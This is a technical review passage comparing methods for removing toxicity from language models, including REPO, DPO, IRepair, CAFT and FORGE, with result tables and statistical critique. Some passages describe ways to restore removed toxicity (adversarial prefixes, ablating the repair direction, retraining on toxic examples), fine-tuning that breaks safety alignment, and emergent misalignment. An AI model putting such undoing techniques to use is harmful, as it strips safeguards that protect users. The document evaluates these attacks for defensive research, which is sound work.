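REPO, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, applies a token-level loss to the model's internal vectors. Its designers, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, wanted to remove the features that separate toxic text from polite text, because DPO leaves them in place. They used Lee and colleagues' pairs. One training step goes as follows:

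1. Run the model on a batch of prompts, each followed once by its polite continuation and once by its toxic one.
2. At every token of the polite sequences, calculate the KL divergence between the reference model's next-token probabilities and the repaired model's.
3. Pass each token's vector from the final block to a discriminator, a small two-layer network that estimates the probability $q_t$ that the vector came from a toxic sequence.
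4. Update the discriminator to improve its estimates, and update the language model to make them worse while keeping the KL divergence low.

The discriminator's loss, $L_{\mathrm{dom}}$, is the average of $-\log q_t$ over tokens in toxic sequences and $-\log(1-q_t)$ over tokens in polite ones. The discriminator minimises it, while the language model minimises

$$\alpha\, L_{\mathrm{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{dom}}$$

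where $L_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is the KL term and $\alpha$ sets the balance. If the discriminator gives a toxic token a probability of 0.9, that token's loss is 0.105. A pure guess of 0.5 gives 0.693. Training therefore pushes the vectors towards a state in which the discriminator can only guess. The KL term holds the polite text's predictions in place, so the toxic vectors have to do most of the moving. The final block's vector determines the next-token probabilities, and if the vectors after toxic text match those after polite text, the model should carry on politely.

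Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues use $\alpha$ to weight the KL term in this formula, but in their list of settings they describe it as the weight on the discriminator's loss. Their value of 0.2 for GPT-2 could therefore mean either a light or a heavy KL penalty.

REPO does not require anyone to mark which tokens are insulting. It labels every token in a toxic sequence as toxic, including "is" and "about". The method is token-level because its discriminator classifies one token's vector at a time. Vectors that occur in both toxic and non-toxic sequences get opposite labels, so the pushes on them roughly cancel, and most of the pressure falls on vectors that occur only in toxic text.

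Because of the same cancellation, the loss barely acts on the point where the two continuations diverge. In the example above, the vector at "a" determines the probabilities of both "realist" and "moron". This vector is identical in the two sequences, so the discriminator cannot tell the copies apart, and the KL term keeps the probability of "moron" near its old value. REPO acts more directly on what the model writes after that point. This suits the challenge prompts, many of which are already toxic before the model adds a word, but REPO may do less to prevent the first insult in an innocent sentence.

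### How well REPO's repair lasted

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared REPO with DPO and with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of the rejected continuation and trains on the preferred one separately. They then tried to restore the toxicity in four ways. Two retrain the model briefly, on ten toxic examples or on a larger number of polite ones. The other two do not change the weights. One searches for a prompt prefix that makes the repaired model's internal vectors resemble the original's. The other finds the average direction in which the repair moved each block's vectors and removes it during generation. The table gives toxicity scores on the challenge prompts, on which GPT-2 medium scored 51.3 and Gemma-2B scored 48.6 before repair.

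| Test | GPT-2: REPO | GPT-2: DPO | GPT-2: NPO | Gemma: REPO | Gemma: DPO | Gemma: NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After repair | 20.6 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.4 | 43.9 |
| Retrained on toxic examples | 29.4 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 25.7 | 30.4 | 46.1 |
| Retrained on polite examples | 20.7 | 23.7 | 24.5 | 21.6 | 30.4 | 45.3 |
| Adversarial prefix | 20.8 | 66.0 | 34.7 | 21.7 | 26.9 | 47.2 |
| Repair direction removed | 30.8 | 31.5 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 44.2 |

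Straight after the repair, REPO leads DPO by only about 2 points in GPT-2 and 3 in Gemma, but the differences are larger afterwards. Relearning is slower after REPO, though it still happens. Ten toxic examples restored 29 percent of the toxicity that REPO had removed from GPT-2, compared with 46 percent for DPO and 52 percent for NPO. The adversarial prefix had almost no effect after REPO, but it made the DPO-repaired GPT-2 more toxic than the original model.

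By contrast, removing the repair direction in GPT-2 raised REPO's score by 10.2 points and DPO's by 9.1, which left the two almost level. In this model at least, much of REPO's effect seems to be a shift that can be undone by removing one direction per block, much like the shift Lee and colleagues found after DPO. In Gemma, the same test hardly affected any of the methods. Gemma's DPO results probably contain a copying error, since the scores after toxic and polite retraining are identical on two separate test sets.

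REPO caused little measurable damage. GPT-2 small's perplexity on WikiText-2 rose only from 28.0 to 28.2 while its toxicity fell from 51.2 to 19.1, and its continuations overlapped with the real text as much as before. Training the same model on the polite continuations alone, which amounts to DAPT, lowered toxicity only to 44.5 and raised perplexity to 45.8. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemma scored 41.8 percent before repair and between 42.2 and 42.3 after REPO, DPO or NPO. REPO and DPO thus preserved general ability about equally well, so the reason to prefer REPO is its durability.

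It's less clear that the narrow objective caused that durability. REPO's learning rate was five times DPO's for both models in the table, and REPO moved GPT-2's weights substantially further. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues cite earlier evidence that unlearning methods resist relearning better when they move the weights further. Tuning DPO to move the weights as far as REPO does would help separate the two explanations. Acting on internal vectors is also not enough by itself, since two older methods that do so, RMU and circuit breakers, left both models more toxic than DPO did in nearly every test.

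### A localised effect without localised weights

The conference abstract for *REPO* credits the method with "deep, localized edits to toxicity-encoding neurons", but the evidence mostly concerns activations, not weights. Training could change every parameter in GPT-2 and used LoRA in Gemma. In GPT-2, REPO's extra changes to the weights were largest from the middle blocks to the last. If the weight changes were localised, a developer could get a localised repair without choosing a location, and there would be much less reason to use methods such as IRepair.

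REPO's effect is localised to particular tokens. For one toxic sample prompt, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared the vectors at every block and token before and after repair. REPO changed them mainly at the toxic words and in the later blocks, whereas DPO and NPO made smaller changes across more of the sentence. Weights can change everywhere and still have such a narrow effect, because a neuron contributes little to the output for inputs that barely activate it.

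They also tested the token-level design by averaging the vectors over short segments before passing them to the discriminator. The changes then spread across the sentence, and the trade-off between toxicity and general performance got worse. This is the best evidence that the narrow objective keeps the changes localised, though the spread was again shown for only one prompt.

REPO stands out less when activations are measured over all the toxic prompts. REPO, DPO and NPO all changed activations most in the neurons most aligned with the toxicity direction or most opposed to it. REPO changed the aligned neurons more than the other two did, but some of that difference may come from its larger overall change to the model.

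The cause of the concentration in later blocks is also uncertain. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues attribute it to the discriminator's position at the final block. But DPO's gradient also enters the network through the final block, so position alone can't explain the difference. This evidence doesn't identify the weights that cause toxicity or show that training only the later blocks would work as well.

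### Holding some tokens more tightly than others

A developer can also localise the constraint. The evidence here is indirect, because it concerns how to preserve a behaviour during later training, not how to remove one. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a chat model's answer, where a refusal usually begins. They therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that holds those tokens close to the original model and leaves later ones freer:

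$$L = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

The reference model here is the safe model before fine-tuning. The gradient is that of ordinary NLL training multiplied, at each token, by a weight of $2\sigma(-\beta_t r_t)$, where $r_t$ is the logarithm in the formula. At the start $r_t$ is zero and every weight is 1. As a token becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, its weight shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster:

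| Rise in the token's probability | Weight at $\beta_t = 0.1$ | Weight at $\beta_t = 0.5$ | Weight at $\beta_t = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twofold | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Tenfold | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Qi and colleagues set the constraint strength to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Learning at the early positions therefore nearly stops once their probabilities have moved far from the starting model's, while later positions train almost normally.

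Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5 percent of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a harmless summarising task raised this to 23.4 percent with the ordinary loss and 3.2 percent with the constrained loss. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the rate was 88.9 percent with the ordinary loss and 4.6 percent with the constrained one. The constraint lowered the summarising score slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1. It reduced accuracy on school mathematics more, from 41.7 to 37.4 percent.

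Position can substitute for a label here because refusals nearly always come at the start of a response. The same schedule would make little sense for toxicity, since an insult can come anywhere. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects tokens by content instead. It compares a safety-trained model with its base model on harmful questions and constrains the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most. A developer could build a similar list for toxicity, but it would share some of the weaknesses of a list of banned words.

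### Closing off a concept during training

Concept-ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, aims at internal directions. Its purpose is to let a model learn a narrow task without picking up an unwanted wider trait. Researchers first look for directions in the model's vectors that seem to represent the unwanted concept. During training, they remove each vector's component along such a direction $d$ of length 1:

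$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, then $h' = (0, 4)$. Later parts of the network receive no information along $d$ from this point, and the gradient passing back through it has no component along $d$. Training therefore can't lower the loss by strengthening the concept there, and has to fit the examples another way. The researchers stop removing the component after training, so the finished model runs normally.

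The main test used code with hidden security holes, which can cause emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that CAFT reduced the broad misalignment roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Drake and Eberstadt also reduced misalignment in Qwen2.5 by keeping training perpendicular to a single direction, but steering away from such a direction backfired in some other runs.

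These results are indirect evidence about repair, because CAFT prevents a fault from arising. The method also takes a good deal of work, because people have to interpret the directions separately for each model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that nobody has shown whether CAFT works across the much wider range of model families and sizes (4 to 671 billion parameters) in that paper's experiments.

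*BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a softer version of the same idea. It penalises chosen internal features only when training pushes them past their original level in the harmful direction. But the misalignment could return with prolonged training, which suggests that the model can sometimes learn the trait in ways the chosen features don't cover.

### When the labels are wrong or the harm has no location

A narrow objective depends on a person or program identifying the right target. Unlearning research gives some idea of how much errors in the target matter, though only indirectly, because it removes facts rather than behaviours. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to forget invented authors. Their score is the amount of forgetting minus the damage to knowledge that the model should keep. With a training loss that weakens as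 a token becomes unlikely, the score was 41.5 without token labels, 58.5 with labels that a small scorer had learned during training, and 86.2 with correct labels. A loss designed to account for uncertainty in the learned labels raised the score with those labels to 78.1.

Good labels can more than double the benefit, but much of it is lost with imperfect labels unless the loss function allows for their errors. Even correct labels don't make up for a poor loss function. When Yüce and colleagues pushed the marked tokens' probabilities down without limit, the model scored only 39.5 with correct labels. Filtering pretraining data may tolerate labelling errors better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, even with imperfect labels.

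Some toxic text has no toxic token to label, such as "She'd make a fine manager if the job were fetching coffee." *ToxCCIn* (2021) notes that sarcasm and metaphor often leave no identifiable toxic span, and *ToxiREX* (2026) adds that many posts make sense only within their conversation. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) found no marked span in 6.1 percent of the toxic comments in one collection and 1.8 percent in another. Those shares are small, but they describe what people wrote online, and a model whose repair targeted only offensive words might well produce a higher share of insults that contain none.

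REPO is less exposed to this problem than a loss that needs marked words. Its labels cover whole sequences, and a token's vector also carries information about the words before it, so the vector at "coffee" could in principle reveal the insult. REPO may not learn to use this information, however, because its classifier-steered training examples probably favour open insults, and Perspective API often misses implied ones.

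Flattery is even harder to label. "That's a great plan" is flattery only if the plan is bad, so labelling the words requires assessing the plan. A whole-response loss such as DPO's can use a judgment of the complete exchange, but it also lowers the probability of the harmless words around the flattery.

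## Which methods removed most toxicity at least cost

Both Imtiaz et al. and Li and Wang compared DAPT, DAPT + KL, DPO, IRepair and IRepair + KL. In both studies, IRepair + KL left the least toxicity on average and did relatively little harm to perplexity, and plain IRepair came second on toxicity. On the three models used in both studies, the other three methods ranked in exactly opposite orders. Li and Wang's repeated runs also vary so much that many differences between methods could be due to chance.

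### The first comparison: one run per method

Imtiaz and colleagues measured toxicity on 1,199 challenge prompts. The first table gives the toxicity scores, and the second gives perplexity on WikiText-2 and then on LAMBADA.

| Toxicity | Unrepaired | DAPT | DAPT + KL | DPO | IRepair | IRepair + KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 41.5 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 15.0 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 39.7 | 5.2 | 22.7 | 10.7 | 4.7 |
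| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 40.9 | 31.6 | 37.9 | 12.3 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Mean | 43.6 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 8.0 | 4.9 |

| Perplexity | Unrepaired | DAPT | DAPT + KL | DPO | IRepair | IRepair + KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 19.4 / 30.4 | 27.0 / 43.6 | 23.0 / 34.7 | 24.1 / 38.8 | 20.9 / 32.5 | 22.4 / 30.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.4 / 28.1 | 23.0 / 38.9 | 20.1 / 34.7 | 21.0 / 36.3 | 18.2 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 31.8 |
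| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 14.6 / 24.2 | 17.0 / 27.7 | 16.2 / 27.3 | 16.7 / 26.4 | 16.6 / 27.2 | 16.5 / 26.9 |
| Mean | 17.1 / 27.6 | 22.3 / 36.8 | 19.8 / 32.3 | 20.6 / 33.8 | 18.6 / 29.6 | 19.0 / 29.9 |

The IRepair paper reports in its abstract that its method repairs errors 43.6 percent more effectively than DPO. This is the relative difference between the 88.7 percent of toxicity that IRepair + KL removed and the 61.8 percent that DPO removed.

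Toxicity scores varied widely between models. DAPT + KL averaged 19.0, but its individual scores were 5.2, 13.9 and 37.9. Imtiaz and colleagues write that both versions of IRepair beat every other method on every model, but on GPT-2 XL the toxicity score after DAPT + KL was half that after plain IRepair. On GPT-Neo, DAPT + KL and DPO raised perplexity slightly less than IRepair did on at least one of the two texts.

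Imtiaz and colleagues argue that IRepair still had the better trade-off on GPT-Neo, because its toxicity score divided by its perplexity was lower. This ratio is a poor measure, since a method can improve it by making perplexity worse. A repair that left toxicity at 10 and doubled perplexity from 15 to 30 would halve its ratio. The separate toxicity and perplexity scores are better evidence for IRepair. On GPT-Neo, it removed 35 points of toxicity while DAPT + KL removed 3, and its perplexity on WikiText-2 was only 0.4 higher.

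They also report a mean of 4.9 ± 0.1 for IRepair + KL and take the small error as a sign of stability. The 0.1 is the standard error across the three models, each repaired once with the same random seed. It shows that the method did about equally well on all three, but it doesn't measure how much the result for any one model would vary if the repair were run again.

### The second comparison: repeated runs

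Li and Wang repeated the comparison in October 2025 with the same three models and Pythia 2.8B. These are the models' toxicity scores after training on all the repair data, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Toxicity | Unrepaired | DAPT | DAPT + KL | DPO | IRepair | IRepair + KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 41.9 | 28.2 ± 9.0 | 30.9 ± 16.6 | 30.6 ± 5.2 | 19.2 ± 7.4 | 14.8 |
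| GPT-2 XL | 44.8 | 12.8 ± 6.8 | 14.9 ± 12.2 | 27.0 ± 7.6 | 15.3 ± 3.5 | 10.5 ± 2.2 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 39.7 | 32.1 ± 11.1 | 32.0 ± 13.2 | 23.5 ± 8.5 | 20.8 ± 12.2 | 10.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 39.0 | 33.8 ± 3.1 | 35.9 ± 4.2 | 12.2 ± 5.3 | 18.8 ± 8.9 | 24.1 ± 11.2 |
| Mean | 41.3 | 26.7 | 28.4 | 23.3 | 18.5 | 15.0 |

The two scores without a standard deviation are calculated from Li and Wang's relative scores, which give each half-data repair's score as a percentage of the full-data repair's score.

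IRepair + KL had the lowest average toxicity on the three smaller models. On Pythia, the largest, DPO did best and IRepair + KL came third. The ranking from the smaller models may therefore not hold for larger ones, though one model isn't enough to show that DPO improves relative to IRepair as models grow.

The next table gives the average of the WikiText-2 and LAMBADA perplexities for each model, and the average time for a repair.

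| Perplexity | Unrepaired | DAPT | DAPT + KL | DPO | IRepair | IRepair + KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 25.9 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 26.9 | 31.2 | 28.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 23.7 | 35.8 | 29.1 | 36.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 20.2 | 33.8 | 24.6 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 22.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.3 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 19.9 |
| Mean | 21.5 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 23.8 |
| Mean repair time | – | 49 min | 45 min | 31 min | 76 min | 54 min |

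IRepair + KL raised perplexity the least, by 11 percent on average, compared with 61 percent for DAPT and about 22 percent for the other three methods. DPO's average depends heavily on GPT-2 XL, where its LAMBADA perplexity was 44.78 with a standard deviation of 14.60. Because 44.78 is also the unrepaired model's toxicity score, it may be a copying error. If it is correct, some runs badly damaged the model. On the other three models, DPO raised perplexity by 11 percent and IRepair + KL by 14 percent.

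Plain IRepair was the slowest method on all four models, although it had been faster than DAPT on two of the three models in Imtiaz and colleagues' tests. DPO was the fastest on average in both studies.

Li and Wang also add toxicity and the two perplexities together to get a single score. DPO has the best score on Pythia, and IRepair + KL has the best on the other three models. But the sum treats one point of toxicity as equal to one point of perplexity, and a developer might value them differently. On GPT-2 Large, for example, DPO kept perplexity closest to the original but left about twice as much toxicity as IRepair + KL.

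### The effects of the penalty, the scope and the objective

Adding the KL penalty to DAPT lowered average perplexity on every model in both studies. In Li and Wang's tests, it prevented nearly two thirds of the damage that plain DAPT did, and toxicity changed by less than 3 points on each model. In Imtiaz and colleagues' tests, DAPT's average toxicity was 9 points lower with the penalty, but only because GPT-2 XL's score fell from 39.7 to 5.2. Toxicity was slightly higher with the penalty on the other two models.

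The KL penalty may have limited the repair on GPT-Neo. In Imtiaz and colleagues' test, DAPT + KL removed only 3 of the model's 41 points of toxicity. When Li and Wang used the method with either half of the training data, GPT-Neo became slightly more toxic than before.

With IRepair, the penalty more often helped reduce toxicity. It did so on all three models in the first study and on three of the four in the second. It also lowered perplexity on all four models in the second study, but hardly changed it on average in the first.

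Comparing DAPT with IRepair, and DAPT + KL with IRepair + KL, gives an indication of the effect of updating only part of the model. The two studies contain 14 such pairs. IRepair had lower toxicity in 13 of them, though sometimes by very little. The exception was GPT-2 XL without the penalty in Li and Wang's study, where IRepair scored 15.3 and DAPT 12.8. IRepair's average perplexity was also lower in 13 of the 14 pairs, all except Pythia with the penalty. IRepair's advantage on both measures is the most consistent result in the two studies, but it may not be due to partial updating alone, because IRepair also chose its blocks with toxic examples and, in the first study, took much larger steps.

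The effect of the objective is harder to isolate. DAPT and DPO both update every parameter, and Imtiaz and colleagues used the same learning rate for both. In both studies, DPO left more toxicity than DAPT on GPT-2 Large and less on GPT-Neo. On GPT-2 XL, DPO left less toxicity than DAPT in the first study and more in the second. On Pythia, which only Li and Wang tested, toxicity was more than 20 points lower with DPO. A preference objective therefore seems to help on some models but not others.

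Neither study applied DPO's objective to a single block. DPO and IRepair differ in both scope and objective, so comparing them can't show whether a localised version of DPO would beat both.

### How much of the ranking could be chance

The number of runs behind each of Li and Wang's figures seems to be five, because every repair time they report ends in an even tenth of a second, as an average of five whole numbers does. If two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

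$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance, and with only five runs the threshold should be somewhat higher. These are the most important differences on the two largest models:

| Model | Comparison | Difference in toxicity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO ahead of IRepair | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO ahead of IRepair + KL | 11.9 | 5.5 |
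| Pythia 2.8B | DPO ahead of DAPT | 21.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | IRepair + KL ahead of DAPT | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | IRepair + KL ahead of DAPT + KL | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | IRepair + KL ahead of DPO | 16.5 | 3.5 |

On Pythia, DPO clearly beat DAPT, but its advantage over IRepair + KL is borderline. On GPT-2 XL, IRepair + KL clearly beat DPO. The evidence doesn't show that it removed more toxicity than DAPT, although it raised perplexity far less.

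This spread also makes single runs hard to trust. DAPT + KL had a standard deviation of 12 to 17 points on the three models that both studies used. If Imtiaz and colleagues' runs varied as much, a different seed could have produced very different scores for this method. Their results for IRepair + KL seem more reliable, because the three scores were within half a point of one another, which would be unlikely if each could easily have been 10 points higher. Li and Wang's runs of IRepair + KL were less consistent, with a standard deviation of 2 points on GPT-2 XL but 11 on Pythia.

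If Li and Wang did test on only 50 prompts, their results have a sampling error that the spread between runs doesn't measure. Suppose the scores of individual continuations have a standard deviation of 30, which is plausible on a scale of 0 to 100. An average over 50 prompts then has a standard error of 4.2, compared with 0.9 for 1,199 prompts. Some of this error cancels when every method is tested on the same prompts, but a method that happens to work unusually well on those 50 would still look better than it is, however many times the researchers repeated the training.

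### Learning rates and the length of training

Imtiaz and colleagues tuned these learning rates on a small development set:

| Method | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| DAPT | 0.000001 |
| DPO | 0.000001 |
| DAPT + KL | 0.000005 |
| IRepair | 0.00002 |
| IRepair + KL | 0.00005 |

IRepair + KL's learning rate was thus 50 times DPO's. Tuning the rate separately for each method is fairer than using one rate for all, since a rate that suits a single block might ruin a model when every parameter is updated. But Imtiaz and colleagues found that a higher rate usually removed more toxicity and did more damage to general performance. The chosen rate therefore sets the trade-off between the two, and their tables show each method at only one trade-off. Running every method at several rates and comparing toxicity at equal perplexity would show whether IRepair is better at every trade-off.

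The two studies seem to have trained models with DAPT to different degrees. Li and Wang took standard settings from earlier work and tuned them lightly. DAPT raised WikiText-2 perplexity by 47 percent on GPT-2 XL and 56 percent on GPT-Neo in their study, compared with 32 and 17 percent in Imtiaz and colleagues' study. Larger or longer updates could explain why DAPT removed much more toxicity from GPT-2 XL in Li and Wang's study. They didn't lower toxicity further on GPT-Neo, where it was about 32 after DAPT in both studies.

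Imtiaz and colleagues' stopping rule may add to the variation. It depends on the held-out loss, which measures how well the model predicts polite text, not how toxic the text it generates is. Two runs could therefore stop at similar losses with quite different toxicity scores.

### Sensitivity to the repair data

Li and Wang mainly asked whether developers can repair a model with fewer examples if they choose them well. They trained each method on half the data, selected in six ways. The simplest was random selection. K-Center picks representative examples, GraNd ranks examples by gradient size, and CCS tries to cover the whole range of difficulty. Their own selection method, SAPS, groups examples by meaning and keeps those furthest from the centre of each group. They also tested a partly random version of SAPS. The table gives the difference in toxicity between the best and worst of the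 six selections.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | 15.1 | 16.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| DAPT + KL | 11.1 | 30.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| DPO | 4.1 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| IRepair | 13.4 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| IRepair + KL | 11.1 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 9.3 |

The choice of examples affected DPO much less than the other methods, for which the average difference was 11 or 12 points. Li and Wang suggest this is because DPO learns from the contrast within each pair and depends less on which texts the pairs contain.

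Li and Wang conclude that choosing the data matters as much as choosing the repair method, but the spread between runs makes that doubtful. If a method's runs have a standard deviation of 10 and each figure averages five runs, the best and worst of six figures will differ by about 11 points on average even if data selection has no effect. Many of the paper's standard deviations are about that large, so most of the differences in the table are roughly what chance would produce.

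The clearest exception is DAPT + KL on GPT-2 XL, which scored 36.2 with K-Center and 5.3 with SAPS. The 5.3 is half of IRepair + KL's score on the same model with all the data, and almost the same as the 5.2 that DAPT + KL reached in the first study. A method that updates every parameter can evidently remove as much toxicity as IRepair + KL, but not reliably.

More data didn't reliably help either. With examples selected by SAPS, DAPT + KL's toxicity score on GPT-2 XL was 5.3 with 50 percent of the data, 23.4 with 70 percent and 29.9 with 90 percent. With all the data it was 14.9. Li and Wang suggest that the extra examples were redundant or noisy, but that doesn't explain why the score halved when the last tenth was added. Variation between runs seems a simpler explanation.

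For DPO, the amount of data appeared to matter more than how it was selected. All 24 half-data repairs left more toxicity than the full-data repair of the same model, by 7 to 12 points on average. On GPT-2 XL, DPO's results were stable between 30 and 90 percent of the data, so Li and Wang describe it as largely insensitive to data volume, but throughout that range it achieved less than half the reduction it achieved with all the data. The last tenth of the data seems unlikely to have removed more toxicity than the other nine tenths, so the full-data runs may have differed in some other way, perhaps by training for longer.

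Choosing examples can also take more time than it saves. CCS took 3.7 hours to select half the data for IRepair on GPT-2 Large, while a repair with all the data took 75 minutes. Random selection took a tenth of a second and SAPS about 10 seconds.

### Newer models and methods

A search found no 2026 studies that compare these five methods on larger, instruction-tuned models. Imtiaz and colleagues limited their study to models without alignment training. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared REPO with DPO on GPT-2 and the base version of Gemma-2B, but did not include IRepair. In *CausalDetox*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned selected attention heads in the larger Llama-3-8B, but compared the result with the unmodified model and run-time steering, not with full-parameter fine-tuning.

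The closest newer comparison covers smaller models and different methods. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, repaired five models of up to 3 billion parameters using only 42 prompts. They wanted to reduce gender bias, which they measured as differences in toxicity between continuations about different groups, but they also report average toxicity. Their method edits the model one token at a time:

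1. Generate a continuation and find the first point at which a classifier scores the text so far above 0.1 for toxicity.
2. Remove each of the last five tokens in turn to find the one that contributes most to the score.
3. Try the model's 30 most likely tokens in that place, and sort them into toxic and acceptable ones.
4. Edit the weights so that the likeliest acceptable token beats the toxic ones.
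5. Generate the continuation again, and undo the edit if toxicity has risen by more than 0.02.

Two versions differ in step 4. FORGE-NS edits feed-forward matrices in the middle and later layers, avoiding directions that matter for neutral text. FORGE-QP edits the output matrix $W$, which turns the final vector $h$ into a score for each token. For an acceptable token $j$ and every toxic candidate $t$, it looks for a small change that satisfies

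$$(W_j - W_t)\cdot h \geq 0.1$$

Because $h$ stays fixed, this condition is linear in $W$ and a solver can meet it exactly. Meeting it guarantees the preferred token in that context, but not in new ones.

Hsu and colleagues compared both versions with full fine-tuning and with LoRA on the output matrix. Each cell gives the percentage of toxicity removed, then the percentage rise in perplexity.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | FORGE-NS | FORGE-QP |
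|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80 / 407 | 68 / 27 | 91 / 3 | 71 / 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 / 8,188 | 47 / 108 | 72 / 0.4 | 76 / 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64 / 3,110 | 59 / 21 | 71 / 0.1 | 90 / 6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 97 / 7,438 | 32 / 69 | 88 / 20 | 87 / 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92 / 29,620 | 19 / 188 | 94 / 11 | 76 / 12 |

Full fine-tuning destroyed all five models' ability to predict ordinary text, but the test's setup made this likely. The training loss lowered the probability of toxic continuations and included an ordinary language-modelling loss on clean prompts to limit the damage. The learning rate was 10 to 50 times the one that Imtiaz and colleagues had found best for DAPT and DPO. Training stopped when the bias measure no longer improved, regardless of perplexity. The results show that full fine-tuning can fail badly with a few dozen examples, but they are weak evidence about how a well-tuned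 DAPT or DPO would perform with thousands.

The LoRA results are more informative because LoRA and FORGE-QP changed the same matrix. FORGE-QP removed more toxicity and did less damage on every model. LoRA was also unstable on GPT-2, where its bias score fluctuated as Hsu and colleagues increased the number of training prompts from 1 to 42. Restricting training to one matrix was therefore not enough to make it safe. FORGE-QP's advantage probably comes more from its explicit constraints and from checking every edit with a classifier than from the small number of parameters it changes.

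## Whether it matters which parameters are updated

IRepair left less toxicity than DAPT in 13 of the 14 comparisons where both methods used a KL penalty or neither did. One possible reason is that IRepair updated the right blocks. Another is that changing one block at a time does less harm, whichever block it is. A single block may also be easier to tune because it works with a wider range of learning rates, in which case full-parameter fine-tuning would do as well with a good learning rate.

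Two comparisons would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Chosen region against a random region of the same size | Random region against all parameters, each at its best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| The right place | chosen region does better | no prediction |
| A smaller change | equal | random region does better |
| Easier tuning | equal | equal |

More than one explanation could be true. Apart from IRepair's own tests, most of the evidence is indirect because it comes from knowledge editing and unlearning.

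### IRepair with a different choice of block

Imtiaz and colleagues tested two altered versions of IRepair. One measures every block's sensitivity on 2,000 toxic examples before training, then updates only the most sensitive block for the whole run. The other chooses a new block at each step, as IRepair does, but updates the least sensitive one. Each cell gives the toxicity score, then perplexity on WikiText-2.

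| Model | Unrepaired | Most sensitive block, chosen at each step | Most sensitive block, fixed in advance | Least sensitive block, chosen at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 41.5 / 19.4 | 7.7 / 20.9 | 45.5 / 20.8 | 36.8 / 21.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 / 17.4 | 10.7 / 18.2 | 37.4 / 18.5 | 47.6 / 21.0 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 40.9 / 14.6 | 5.7 / 16.6 | 39.7 / 14.9 | 38.8 / 15.0 |
| Mean toxicity | 43.55 | 8.03 | 40.87 | 41.08 |
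| GPT-2 Large, with KL | 41.5 / 19.4 | 5.1 / 22.4 | 39.0 / 22.9 | 42.1 / 24.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, with KL | 48.2 / 17.4 | 4.7 / 18.2 | 4.3 / 18.8 | 47.3 / 18.0 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, with KL | 40.9 / 14.6 | 4.9 / 16.5 | 40.6 / 14.9 | 40.9 / 15.0 |
| Mean toxicity, with KL | 43.55 | 4.91 | 27.98 | 43.40 |

Without the penalty, the fixed version did hardly better than the version that updated the least sensitive block, and neither removed much toxicity. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the right-place explanation, because if most of a model's toxicity came from its most sensitive block, training that block should have helped. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a smaller change is enough, since all three versions update one block per step and only one worked reliably.

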